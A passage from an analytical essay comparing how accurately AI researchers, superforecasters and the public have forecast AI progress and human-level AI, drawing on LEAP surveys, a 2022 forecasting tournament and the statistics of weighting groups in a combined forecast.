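The groups were much closer on the longest task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026. The public said 3 hours, the experts 3.4 and the superforecasters 3.5. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, so someone who gave both of the public's median answers would expect each doubling to take seven or eight years. The same calculation gives about three years for the experts and one or two for the superforecasters.

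The longest such task was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and METR had measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a new model before the survey closed. Few members of the public can have considered how fast AI was improving and concluded that task length would double every seven or eight years. They more likely chose a number that seemed reasonable for each of the two questions separately.

### The missing AGI date

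The eighth survey also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Respondents gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and then the year they expected this, assuming it happens.

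Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, LEAP's median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. But both groups gave AGI only an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, so a 50% chance by 2050 under that assumption is a 40% chance overall. A 50% chance overall requires a conditional probability of 62.5%. The experts' conditional probability was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This is approximate because the medians come from separate questions, but the difference matters when comparing LEAP's date with one that doesn't assume AGI will arrive.

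The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey gives no AGI date for the public. The most recent survey with published results is the tenth, from June and July 2026. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* presents the highlights, which cover the possible benefits of AI and include no new AGI dates. Anyone who claims that the public now expects AGI later than experts do is therefore extrapolating from answers to narrower questions.

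The table lists the dates for a 50% chance. In the second row, the researchers and the public answered two years apart and saw different definitions.

| Asked in | Event | Experts | Superforecasters | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | HLMI | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) | not asked | 2039 |
| 2016 and 2018 | HLMI | 2061 | not asked | 2026 |
| 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
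| 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | not reported |

### Both directions in one survey

The gap can also change direction within a single question. In 2025, LEAP's respondents forecast how much of the sales revenue from recently approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with newer AI methods. For 2027, the public forecast 2.5% and the experts 1.6%. For 2030, the two groups' median forecasts didn't differ significantly. For 2040, the public forecast 15% and the experts 25%. A survey that asked about only one of these years would have missed the reversal.

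The average member of the public also gave a higher figure for "rapid" progress by 2030 (26%) than the average expert did (23%). Murphy and colleagues treat these figures as probabilities, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they aren't. The question asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. Someone who is sure progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of a divided panel to call it rapid. The LEAP team changed the wording in its report but said the main findings were unaffected. Either way, a three-point difference on this question is weak evidence that the public expects faster progress.

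A later study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), used similar scenarios and did collect probabilities. It surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents were told to consider what AI could do, even if regulation or social norms delayed its use.

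The table gives the average probabilities in per cent. The superforecasters' moderate figure is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100.

| Scenario | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6 | 45.0 | 40.8 |
| Moderate | 47.4 | 42.4 | 41.0 |
| Rapid | 14.0 | 12.6 | 18.1 |

The public gave rapid progress a higher probability than the economists did, but the economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios combined a slightly higher probability, at 61.4% compared with 59.1%. The public put more probability on both extremes, so which group looks more optimistic depends on whether you count the moderate scenario along with the rapid one. Karger and colleagues also found that differences between groups were small compared with disagreement within them. Every group's median forecast of annual economic growth for 2030 was between 2.4% and 2.5%.

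### Were they answering different questions?

The early surveys asked about machines that could do most or nearly all human work. Most of LEAP's questions are much narrower, such as a benchmark score or a share of car journeys. LEAP also gives people background information and, where possible, past figures. Someone who learns that self-driving cars provide 0.27% of ride-hailing trips may well give a lower forecast than someone who has to guess the current share. The public may have looked optimistic in 2018 and cautious in 2025 partly because the newer questions lead to more cautious answers.

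The public's higher figures for rapid progress fit this explanation, since that question asks about AI in general. LEAP's other general question fits it less well, because in 2025 the public gave a 43% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity or cars, while the experts gave 63%. That question is about impact, though, and someone could expect AI to advance quickly without changing society much.

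Nobody seems to have asked a comparable sample of the public the 2018 question in 2025 or 2026, so it's impossible to say how much of the reversal comes from differences between the questions.

### Were the respondents unusual?

Walsh's readers chose to read an article about AI and then answer a survey about it. Such people are probably more impressed by AI than average, which could account for much of the 22-year gap. But this can't fully explain why non-experts gave early dates in those years, because Zhang and Dafoe didn't recruit through an AI article and their respondents gave an even earlier date.

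LEAP's public sample is also unusual, because its members had already completed long forecasting studies. If careful forecasters tend to expect slower progress, that could explain why this group does. Murphy and colleagues tested a similar idea by comparing members who had been accurate in other studies with members who hadn't. Neither group systematically expected more progress than the other, which also makes it less likely that careless or confused answers created the gap. But everyone they compared had been patient enough to join the panel, so we can't tell from this what less patient people would say.

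### Did people drift to the middle of the scale?

Someone who has no idea how likely something is may say 50%. If many people do this when asked about the next ten years, the combined forecast will put the 50% date about ten years away, regardless of what people believe. The public's 54% for 2028 looks like an example of this.

A simple version of the idea can be tested. Suppose everyone really believes a probability p but reports an answer r that is pulled part of the way towards 50%:

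r = p + s(50 − p)

Here s is the strength of the pull, from 0 for none to 1 for people who always say 50%. The median answer for 2068 was 88%, and p can't be more than 100%, so s can't be more than 0.24. A pull towards 50% moves answers closer to 50% but never past it, so the median belief behind the 54% answer for 2028 must have been at least 54%.

The pilot study's 44% for 2027 was below the middle of the scale, so a lower belief could have been pulled up to it. But the same reasoning limits s to 0.34 there, so the median belief must have been at least 41%. If everyone's answers were pulled by the same proportion, the public did expect HLMI early.

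But people with no opinion may have started near 50% and raised the number for each later date, because a later date should have a higher probability. They might have answered 50%, 70% and 90% whatever the dates were. The public's combined date would then depend on which dates the form listed. If the form had started at 2048 instead of 2028, the combined date might have been about twenty years later. The pilot and the main survey both asked about 10, 20 and 50 years, so comparing them can't rule this out.

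This can't explain Walsh's dates, because his respondents were given the probabilities and picked years. Readers drawn to the middle of his list would have chosen 2050 or 2075, which would have made their 50% date later than 2039. His occupation question is more open to guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 70 occupations would mark 35 on average. The experts marked about 30 and the readers 36.5, so guessing could account for much of the difference, but probably not all of it, because the readers' 95% confidence interval (35.6 to 37.5) lies above 35.

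The economic study allows another test of whether unsure people drift to the middle, since with three scenarios they might give each a third. The public was closer to a third than the economists were on the moderate and rapid scenarios, but further from it on the slow one, which the public put at 40.8% and the economists at 38.6%. Drifting to the middle may partly explain the public's higher figure for rapid progress, but it doesn't fit the result for the slow scenario.

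### News coverage and real changes of opinion

News stories about AI victories could make non-experts expect human-level AI sooner, and Walsh's non-experts had just read one. Later stories about disappointing products could have the opposite effect. Both effects are plausible, but none of these surveys tested for them, for example by showing a news story to only some respondents.

If news coverage did make the public more cautious, that would be a real change of opinion. Researchers certainly changed theirs, moving their HLMI date from 2061 to 2042 between the 2016 and 2024 surveys. That 19-year shift is more than half of the 35-year gap in the 2018 comparison. But if the public had stuck to its date of 2026, the researchers' date would still be 16 years later. If the public's date had instead moved forward with time, staying eight years away as it was in 2018, it would now be 2034, still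 earlier than the researchers' 2042.

The researchers' change of mind therefore can't explain the gap's reversal by itself. Either the public came to expect slower progress, or the newer questions and samples produced the reversal.

LEAP does have repeated answers from the same people, though they cover only nine months. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 compared with past technologies, on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for people who answered both times:

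| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between the experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 because the experts changed their minds more. This is evidence that the groups responded differently to the same nine months of events. But it can't explain the original reversal, because the public was already below the experts in 2025.

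The superforecasters' change also seems to be real. They moved almost twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups halved. They were still below the experts in 2026, even though they gave earlier dates than the experts for AGI and eight-hour tasks in the same survey. Their switch from slower to faster forecasts therefore depends partly on the question.

To separate these explanations, someone would have to ask researchers and a new sample of the public the 2018 question at the same time. Half of each group could answer for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead and the other half for 20, 40 and 80. A random half of the respondents could also see past figures. If the public's date depended on which years the form listed, it would be weak evidence of what people believe. Until someone runs such a survey, there is no good basis for a standard correction to non-experts' dates, because even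 its direction is uncertain.

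## Checking which group has been more accurate

To learn which group's forecasts deserve more trust, someone has to compare both groups' forecasts with what happened. The gap between their dates can't settle this, and nobody can make the comparison for HLMI until it arrives. The evidence so far comes from smaller questions whose answers are now known, such as how well AI would score on a test two years later.

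Experts don't always win such comparisons. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent cold war analysts disagreed about almost everything. He collected testable political and economic forecasts from a wide range of experts and waited to see whether they came true. Harford (2026) recounts this study in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* and writes that the experts were no more accurate than a chimpanzee throwing darts. But Tetlock's experts weren't forecasting technology. The best comparison that includes AI questions comes from a 2022 tournament.

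### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters. The others were domain experts, who typically worked on these threats at universities, research labs or think tanks.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study that uses the tournament's results, describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated the questions again before submitting new individual forecasts. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.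 Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

This discussion could have made the two groups look more alike than experts and superforecasters who had never met. But they still disagreed more about AI than about any other subject, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI timelines with the institute.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. To compare forecasters on questions like these, organisers use a scoring rule, which turns each forecast and its outcome into a number. A common one is the Brier score:

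(p − o)²

Here p is the probability someone gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81, and someone who gave it 25% scores 0.56.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, reports accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary from person to person. If scores follow a bell curve, a participant who scores one standard deviation better than the median is more accurate than about 84% of participants. The summary doesn't name the scoring rule used to calculate the scores.

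### Experts and superforecasters were level, and the public was far behind

Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. If accuracy in each group follows a bell curve, a random member of the more accurate group would beat a random member of the less accurate one about 55% of the time.

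The institute also put questions to a separate sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about where the bottom 3% of participants would be. This is the most direct evidence that a typical layperson's forecast deserves less trust than a typical expert's or superforecaster's. But there are two reasons not to apply the figure directly to AI timelines.

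Some of the gap in accuracy may come from preparation. The experts and superforecasters had months to work on their forecasts and heard each other's arguments, while the public sample took no part in the group debates. A layperson who spent as much time might do better.

The other is the mix of questions, many of which asked about unlikely events that then didn't happen. Someone who gives such an event a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0001, while someone who gives it 20% gets 0.04, which is 400 times worse. A person who isn't used to small probabilities could therefore score much worse on many questions without being any worse at judging AI. The summary doesn't give a separate score for the public's AI forecasts, so it's unclear how far behind they were on that subject.

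A gap in the same direction appears on *ForecastBench*, a test that gives the same questions about future events to people and AI systems. Harford reports that superforecasters score 68.9 on its accuracy scale and ordinary people score 62.8. The questions are also general, such as whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire.

In the tournament, the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. That gain was more than five times the largest accuracy gap between experts and superforecasters. If taking the median had helped the public as much, the public's median forecast would still have been about 0.8 standard deviations less accurate than a typical participant's forecast.

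Individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Even the median forecast didn't beat the trend formula. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions involved slow-moving quantities or rare events, which suit such formulas. Still, a layperson who only extended the trend from past figures would have matched or beaten most of the experts on these 38 questions.

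### What happened on the AI questions

The groups scored equally over 38 questions, but their accuracy could still differ within a single subject. The institute reports four AI results in detail. Three are on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth is from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that each group assigned to what happened.

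| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4 | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25.0 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5 | 20.1 | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6 | 9.7 | 2.5 |

Experts gave every outcome a higher probability than superforecasters did. The ratios in the last column show how strongly each result favours the experts. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour.

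The four outcomes are far from independent, since all of them came about largely because language models improved faster than people expected. A forecaster would have been right or wrong on all four depending on whether they happened to expect that improvement. If the four results amount to one piece of evidence, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. The true ratio is probably much closer to that than to 65 to 1.

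The experts were also wrong, but less so. Averaging the two groups' forecasts with equal weight would have given these outcomes a probability of about 17% on average. Putting all the weight on the experts would have raised this to 24.6%, and no choice of weights could have raised it further, because a weighted average can't be higher than the highest forecast in it.

In climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

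So experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them look better on AI and worse on climate. The selection effect that could explain AGI researchers' early dates would produce this pattern too, because optimists' forecasts look good only if their field advances quickly, as AI did after 2022. I therefore doubt that the experts' lead on the four AI questions comes mainly from knowing more, although there are too few results to tell.

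### From benchmarks to a date for AGI

The tournament also asked for the year in which someone would first publicly demonstrate "advanced AI". This meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to catch it out, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most about 100 hours of play. Another question asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by a given year. Hadshar gives these median answers:

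| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% interval | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

Only nine AI experts answered the question about advanced AI and only five answered the one about Bostrom, while about 30 superforecasters answered each question. One more AI expert with an unusual view could easily have changed the 9%.

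The answers also depended heavily on the question. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked for the chance of AGI by 2070, this time defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy just as profoundly. Superforecasters said 13%, all experts 25% and AI experts 20%. Each figure is lower than the same group's tournament answer for 2050, even though the deadline is 20 years later. The new definition probably explains most of the difference, although the later survey also had more respondents and offered no reward for accuracy.

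The 2022 superforecasters expected slow progress on benchmarks and gave a later date for advanced AI (2060) than the 2022 experts did (2046). If they chose that date because they expected slow progress, they should have moved it earlier when benchmark scores rose faster than they had predicted. That is a reason to trust their date less than the experts' date. It doesn't show that 2046 was right, because the experts underestimated benchmark progress too. And someone could have been wrong about benchmarks but right that advanced AI needs something that benchmarks don't measure.

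These results are also a poor guide to weighting today's forecasts. By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected AGI three years sooner than its experts did. If you now gave superforecasters less weight because they underestimated progress in their 2022 forecasts, you would make the combined date later, even though you were trying to correct for underestimating progress.

### Can short-run accuracy identify good long-run forecasters?

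The organisers hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to believe. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risks by 2100, such as the risk of human extinction. The correlations between short-run accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

As a group, the participants who were most accurate on short-run questions were neither more nor less worried than the rest, so giving them more weight would have barely changed the combined risk estimates. Their long-run forecasts may still turn out to be better, but nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet.

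The test could also have missed a weak relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. Luck can also affect scores a lot when there are only 38 questions, and this pulls correlations towards zero. If half the variation in scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14. Moreover, the institute compared accuracy with people's estimates of risk, which are different from their dates for AGI.

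There are other reasons to be careful about extrapolating from a short record. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But AI researchers' latest HLMI date, 2042, is about 20 times further away than 300 days. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, adds that people who forecast one subject very well don't necessarily forecast others as well. A superforecaster with an excellent record on elections may therefore have only a modest advantage in forecasting AI in 2027, and a smaller one for 2042.

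More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. If he does, the AI experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters gave it (9% against 1%). If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the actual outcome 99% and the AI experts 91%, a ratio of less than 1.1. A negative answer would therefore provide almost no evidence about which group was more accurate, though people will probably quote it as a win for the sceptics.

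### Forecasts since the tournament

Other records also show experts and superforecasters underestimating AI progress. Between 2021 and 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores. According to Sarma and colleagues, both groups' forecasts were much too low on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low. This suggests that knowing the field may help people learn from a surprise, but it's only one more year of evidence about the same kind of question.

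Some of LEAP's forecasts can now be checked too. In late 2025, its experts forecast the best AI system's score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Their median forecasts were 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The best score for 2026 will therefore be at least 19 percentage points above the experts' median forecast.

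The median expert was wrong by about three programming problems, which is a smaller error than it sounds. A commenter on the post points out that the score covers only 15 problems, so 33% means that GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems.

The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't compare the groups' accuracy on this question, and it doesn't seem to have published accuracy scores by group for LEAP as a whole. Such scores would be the best available evidence on how to weight experts, superforecasters and the public.

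In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the longest software task AI would manage by the end of the year. The median forecasts ranged from 3 hours among the public to 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Nobody can score these forecasts until the year is over, but a partial comparison is already possible because METR's latest measurement had passed the public's median before the survey closed. That median will be too low unless METR revises its figures.

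The public's median will be closest only if the final figure stays below 3.2 hours. The superforecasters' will be closest if it goes above 3.45 hours, which seems much more likely given how quickly AI has improved. Even then, the superforecasters would be only slightly more accurate, because the three medians are within half an hour of each other. If the final figure is 10 hours, all three groups will have been badly wrong.

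The main record for skilled amateurs comes from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. The site's combined forecast gives more weight to people who have been right before. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. The analysis compared the site's forecasts with a formula that estimates how likely an event is from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points across all questions and by 0.88 points on AI questions.

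On AI questions, Metaculus users forecast better than a simple rule, but by a smaller margin than usual. Alexander notes that the margin could be smaller because AI is harder to forecast, the site asks harder questions about it, or its users know less about it. No group of AI researchers answered the same 56 questions, so the analysis can't show whether researchers would have done better.

### How well researchers predicted milestones

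The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has asked researchers about smaller milestones as well as HLMI, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. In 2016, 352 researchers gave dates for 32 milestones, including writing a high-school history essay, folding laundry and beating the best human players at the video game *Angry Birds*. Alexander graded their answers around 2023.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 did well. By Alexander's count, they were too early on six milestones and too late on six. They predicted that AI would write a good history essay in 2023, which is when he thinks it happened. The only result outside their 90% intervals was for *Angry Birds*, where AI still hadn't beaten the best players.

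A new group of researchers answered the same survey questions in 2022. This time Alexander counts nine milestones that arrived earlier than the researchers expected and none that arrived on time or late. Eight of the nine were outside the 90% intervals. AI had already reached some of them before the survey, including expert-level poker, which the researchers predicted for 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and reached another five, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

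The count of nine milestones early and none late is weaker evidence against the researchers than it looks. The earliest date on the 2022 list was 2024, so anything AI had achieved by 2023 had to count as early, and no milestone could yet count as late. The better evidence is that so many milestones fell outside the researchers' 90% intervals, and that they gave future dates for things that had already happened.

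Researchers were also bad at predicting the order in which AI would master tasks. Alexander finds a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks they expected AI to master soonest and the ones it did master. Inside knowledge ought to help with predicting the order even if the whole field moves faster than expected. But the researchers' forecasts hardly ranked the tasks. In 2022, 16 of the 32 milestones got the same median year, 2027, which suggests that many respondents answered "about five years" for anything that sounded moderately hard.

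Alexander similarly suspects that the 2016 researchers may have been lucky in when they were surveyed. The predicted date for the typical milestone moved only three years later between the two surveys, although they were six years apart. If people always say that a moderately difficult task is several years away, they will look accurate only if someone happens to ask them several years before it is achieved.

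Grading the milestones today would give different results. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to prove new theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and those surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2037. de Neufville writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics. If judges accept that as meeting the milestone, the 2016 forecast was about 40 years too late and the 2022 forecast about 11.

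This is a reason not to treat researchers' dates as precise, but it isn't a reason to prefer anyone else's. An expert who is wrong by ten years still deserves more weight than a layperson who would have been wrong by twenty, though less than one who would have been wrong by five. Nobody seems to have asked the public about the same 32 milestones in 2016 or 2022, so we can't compare the two groups' errors directly.

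### Were the non-experts right all along?

In 2018, the American public's combined forecast put HLMI in 2026, while researchers had put it in 2061. The researchers have since moved their forecast to 2042. That shift alone doesn't show that the public saw something the experts missed, or that non-experts should have had more weight from the start.

The researchers' new date is still a forecast, so their move toward the public's old answer doesn't show that this answer was right. Researchers could move their date later again if progress slowed, and that wouldn't make the public less accurate.

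Suppose that the new date does turn out to be right. One way to score a whole forecast is to go through it year by year and add up the squared errors:

S = Σ (F(t) − H(t))²

F(t) is the forecast probability that HLMI has arrived by year t. H(t) is 0 for every year before it arrives and 1 from then on. If someone puts all their probability on a single year, S is simply the number of years by which they miss. Treating the two old forecasts in this simplified way gives these errors:

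| HLMI arrives in | Public's error (said 2026) | Researchers' error (said 2061) |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 years | 33 years |
| 2035 | 9 years | 26 years |
| 2042 | 16 years | 19 years |
| 2050 | 24 years | 11 years |
| 2061 | 35 years | 0 years |

The public's old forecast will have been more accurate than the researchers' forecast of 2061 if HLMI arrives before about the middle of 2043. If it arrives in 2042, as researchers now predict, the public's date was only slightly better, and both were far off. The readers in Walsh's 2017 survey would have been much more accurate. They said 2039, which would be off by three years, while the AI experts in that survey, who also said 2061, would be off by 19.

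These calculations are rough because they ignore how widely each group spread its probability, whereas a proper score would give people credit for admitting uncertainty. They also use one arrival date for different definitions. The public in 2018 and Walsh's respondents were forecasting easier targets than the researchers' HLMI, so their events should arrive earlier, which would improve the scores of the early forecasts.

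The median respondent to the 2018 survey gave HLMI a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, so that forecast can soon be tested. It will get a Brier score of about 0.21 if HLMI has arrived by then and about 0.29 if it hasn't (lower is better). A 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way. So even if HLMI arrives by 2028, the public's forecast will score only slightly better than a 50% guess, though far better than those of researchers who thought HLMI very unlikely by that date.

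One result also isn't enough to tell insight from luck. If the people who gave early dates in 2018 understood how fast AI was improving, they should have been more accurate on other questions too, such as when AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. No published record shows that they were. The LEAP public respondents of 2025 and 2026 are different people, and they mostly expected less progress than the experts did, so the 2018 result isn't a reason to trust their forecasts. Superforecasters, by contrast, have individual track records.

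The public's early dates would count as a success only if they proved accurate for an event that someone defined in advance and that a neutral judge agrees has happened. Experts would also need to have forecast the same event, under the same definition and at about the same time, and scored worse. The same members of the public would also need to have done better than experts on several questions that didn't all depend on AI moving faster than expected. At least one should be about something AI was slow to achieve, because a group that always gives early dates will win every comparison in a period of fast progress.

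## Choosing the weights

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than the public. But many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, so the results aren't enough to decide how much weight each group should get in a forecast of HLMI. The weights should also depend on what mistakes each group is likely to make and whether the groups make the same ones.

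### Arguments for counting everyone equally

Nobody has a record of predicting AGI, which is a good reason to avoid extreme weights but not enough to justify equal ones. There is other evidence about who understands the subject. Some people have records on smaller AI questions, and some read measurements of AI progress every month while others have never seen one.

Another argument for including outsiders is that experts share mistakes. AI researchers read the same papers and go to the same conferences. Many have jobs or shares that become more valuable when people expect fast progress, and optimists may be more likely to join the field. If this makes researchers' forecasts too early, asking people outside the field might help. Outsiders share mistakes too, so the benefit depends on how large their errors are and how much they differ from the experts' errors.

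When people's errors differ, combining their guesses can cancel some of the errors out. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) retells Francis Galton's 1907 report that nearly 800 people at a fair guessed the weight of an ox, and their median guess was only nine pounds off. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) mentions three soccer and two tennis tournaments in which predictions based only on whether people recognised the players' names were as accurate as predictions based on official rankings.

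In both cases the non-experts had a useful clue. The people at the fair could see the ox, and athletes usually become famous by winning. It's hard to think of a similar clue that would tell a member of the public whether HLMI is 15 or 50 years away. An AI product's fame may reflect its abilities, but it also depends on its advertising budget.

Equal weights also limit an analyst's bias. Without them, someone who expects HLMI soon can always find a respectable reason to favour whichever group gives early dates. But the analyst still decides what the groups are. If researchers, superforecasters and the public each get a third of the weight, splitting the researchers into "academic" and "industry" raises their combined share to a half, even though all four groups have equal weight. Choosing both the groups and the weights before seeing any dates protects better against bias.

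### Arguments against equality

One objection to equal weights is that experts know more about AI. Researchers can tell which impressive demonstrations will turn into reliable products, which should help them forecast next year's systems. Their advantage is probably smaller for HLMI, but it would be odd if they had none.

The public also gets much of its information about AI from the same few news stories. If those stories exaggerate, thousands of people will make the same mistake. Researchers see the news too, but they have other sources. Nobody seems to have measured how similar laypeople's errors about AI are, so this objection is plausible but untested.

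Some respondents misread the question. A person who thinks HLMI means a chatbot that sounds human will give a date close to the present, and that date isn't a forecast of HLMI. Averaging won't remove this error, because most people who misread a demanding definition will have something easier in mind. Researchers probably misread the question too, since their dates for HLMI and full automation of labor were 69 years apart. Testing everyone would be fairer than discounting the public. The organisers could ask whether a machine that writes excellent software but can't plan a school timetable would count as HLMI, and exclude anyone who says yes.

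Large samples can also swamp small ones, but this is an objection to equal weighting by person, not to equal weighting by group.

### When non-experts improve the average

Whether to include a less accurate group is partly a mathematical question. Suppose we combine the experts' forecasts into one date and the non-experts' forecasts into another. Assume for now that neither date is biased, meaning that over many such questions each group would be too early as much as too late. The error variances v_E and v_N are the average squared errors of the experts and the non-experts, and the square root of each is that group's typical error in years. The covariance c is the average product of the two groups' errors, which is positive if they tend to miss in the same direction.

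If the non-experts get a weight of w and the experts get the rest, the average squared error of the combined date is:

V(w) = (1 − w)²v_E + w²v_N + 2w(1 − w)c

With half the weight each, this becomes (v_E + v_N + 2c)/4. The half-and-half average beats the experts alone if that is less than v_E, which means:

v_N < 3v_E − 2c

This condition is lenient when the errors are independent, because c is then zero. Adding the non-experts at equal weight still helps if their variance is up to three times the experts', which means a typical error up to about 1.7 times as large.

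Half may not be the best weight, though. Setting the slope of V(w) to zero gives the weight that makes the error smallest:

w* = (v_E − c)/(v_E + v_N − 2c)

Suppose the experts' typical error is 10 years and the non-experts' is 15, so v_E = 100 and v_N = 225. The covariance is the correlation between their errors times 10 times 15. The table shows what happens as the correlation rises.

| Correlation | Typical error, half each | Best non-expert weight | Typical error at best weight |
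|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 years | 31% | 8.3 years |
| 0.25 | 10.0 years | 25% | 9.2 years |
| 0.6 | 11.2 years | 7% | 10.0 years |
| 0.67 | 11.5 years | 0% | 10.0 years |

The experts alone would be off by 10 years. If the two groups' errors are independent, equal weighting improves on that by a year, even though the non-experts are clearly worse forecasters. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the benefit disappears. At 0.6, equal weighting makes the estimate worse than the experts' alone, and even the best weight improves on the experts by only about two weeks. Above two-thirds, the best weight for non-experts is negative, which would move the estimate away from their answer. A linear pool doesn't allow negative weights, so non-experts would get zero.

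If both groups are equally accurate, the best weight for each is one half, however correlated their errors are (unless the errors are identical, in which case the weights don't matter). Experts and superforecasters are roughly equally accurate if their similar scores in the tournament carry over to HLMI.

Real groups are probably biased, but the formulas still work if v_E, v_N and c include the bias. Suppose that, on top of the independent errors above, researchers tend to be 10 years too early and the public 10 years too late. The researchers' typical error rises to 14.1 years, while the error of the half-and-half average stays at 9.0. If both groups tend to be 10 years too late, the average is off by 13.5 years, hardly better than the researchers alone. The case for including non-experts is therefore strongest if their bias runs in the opposite direction to the researchers'. It is hard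 to tell from the surveys whether it does, because the public gave earlier dates than researchers in 2018 but mostly expected slower progress than experts in 2025.

The same algebra applies to a linear pool. For any year, a group's error is the difference between the probability it gave and the outcome (0 or 1).

### A thousand similar answers

The number of people in a group matters much less than it seems to. Suppose each of n people has a typical error of σ years, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The variance of their average is:

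σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

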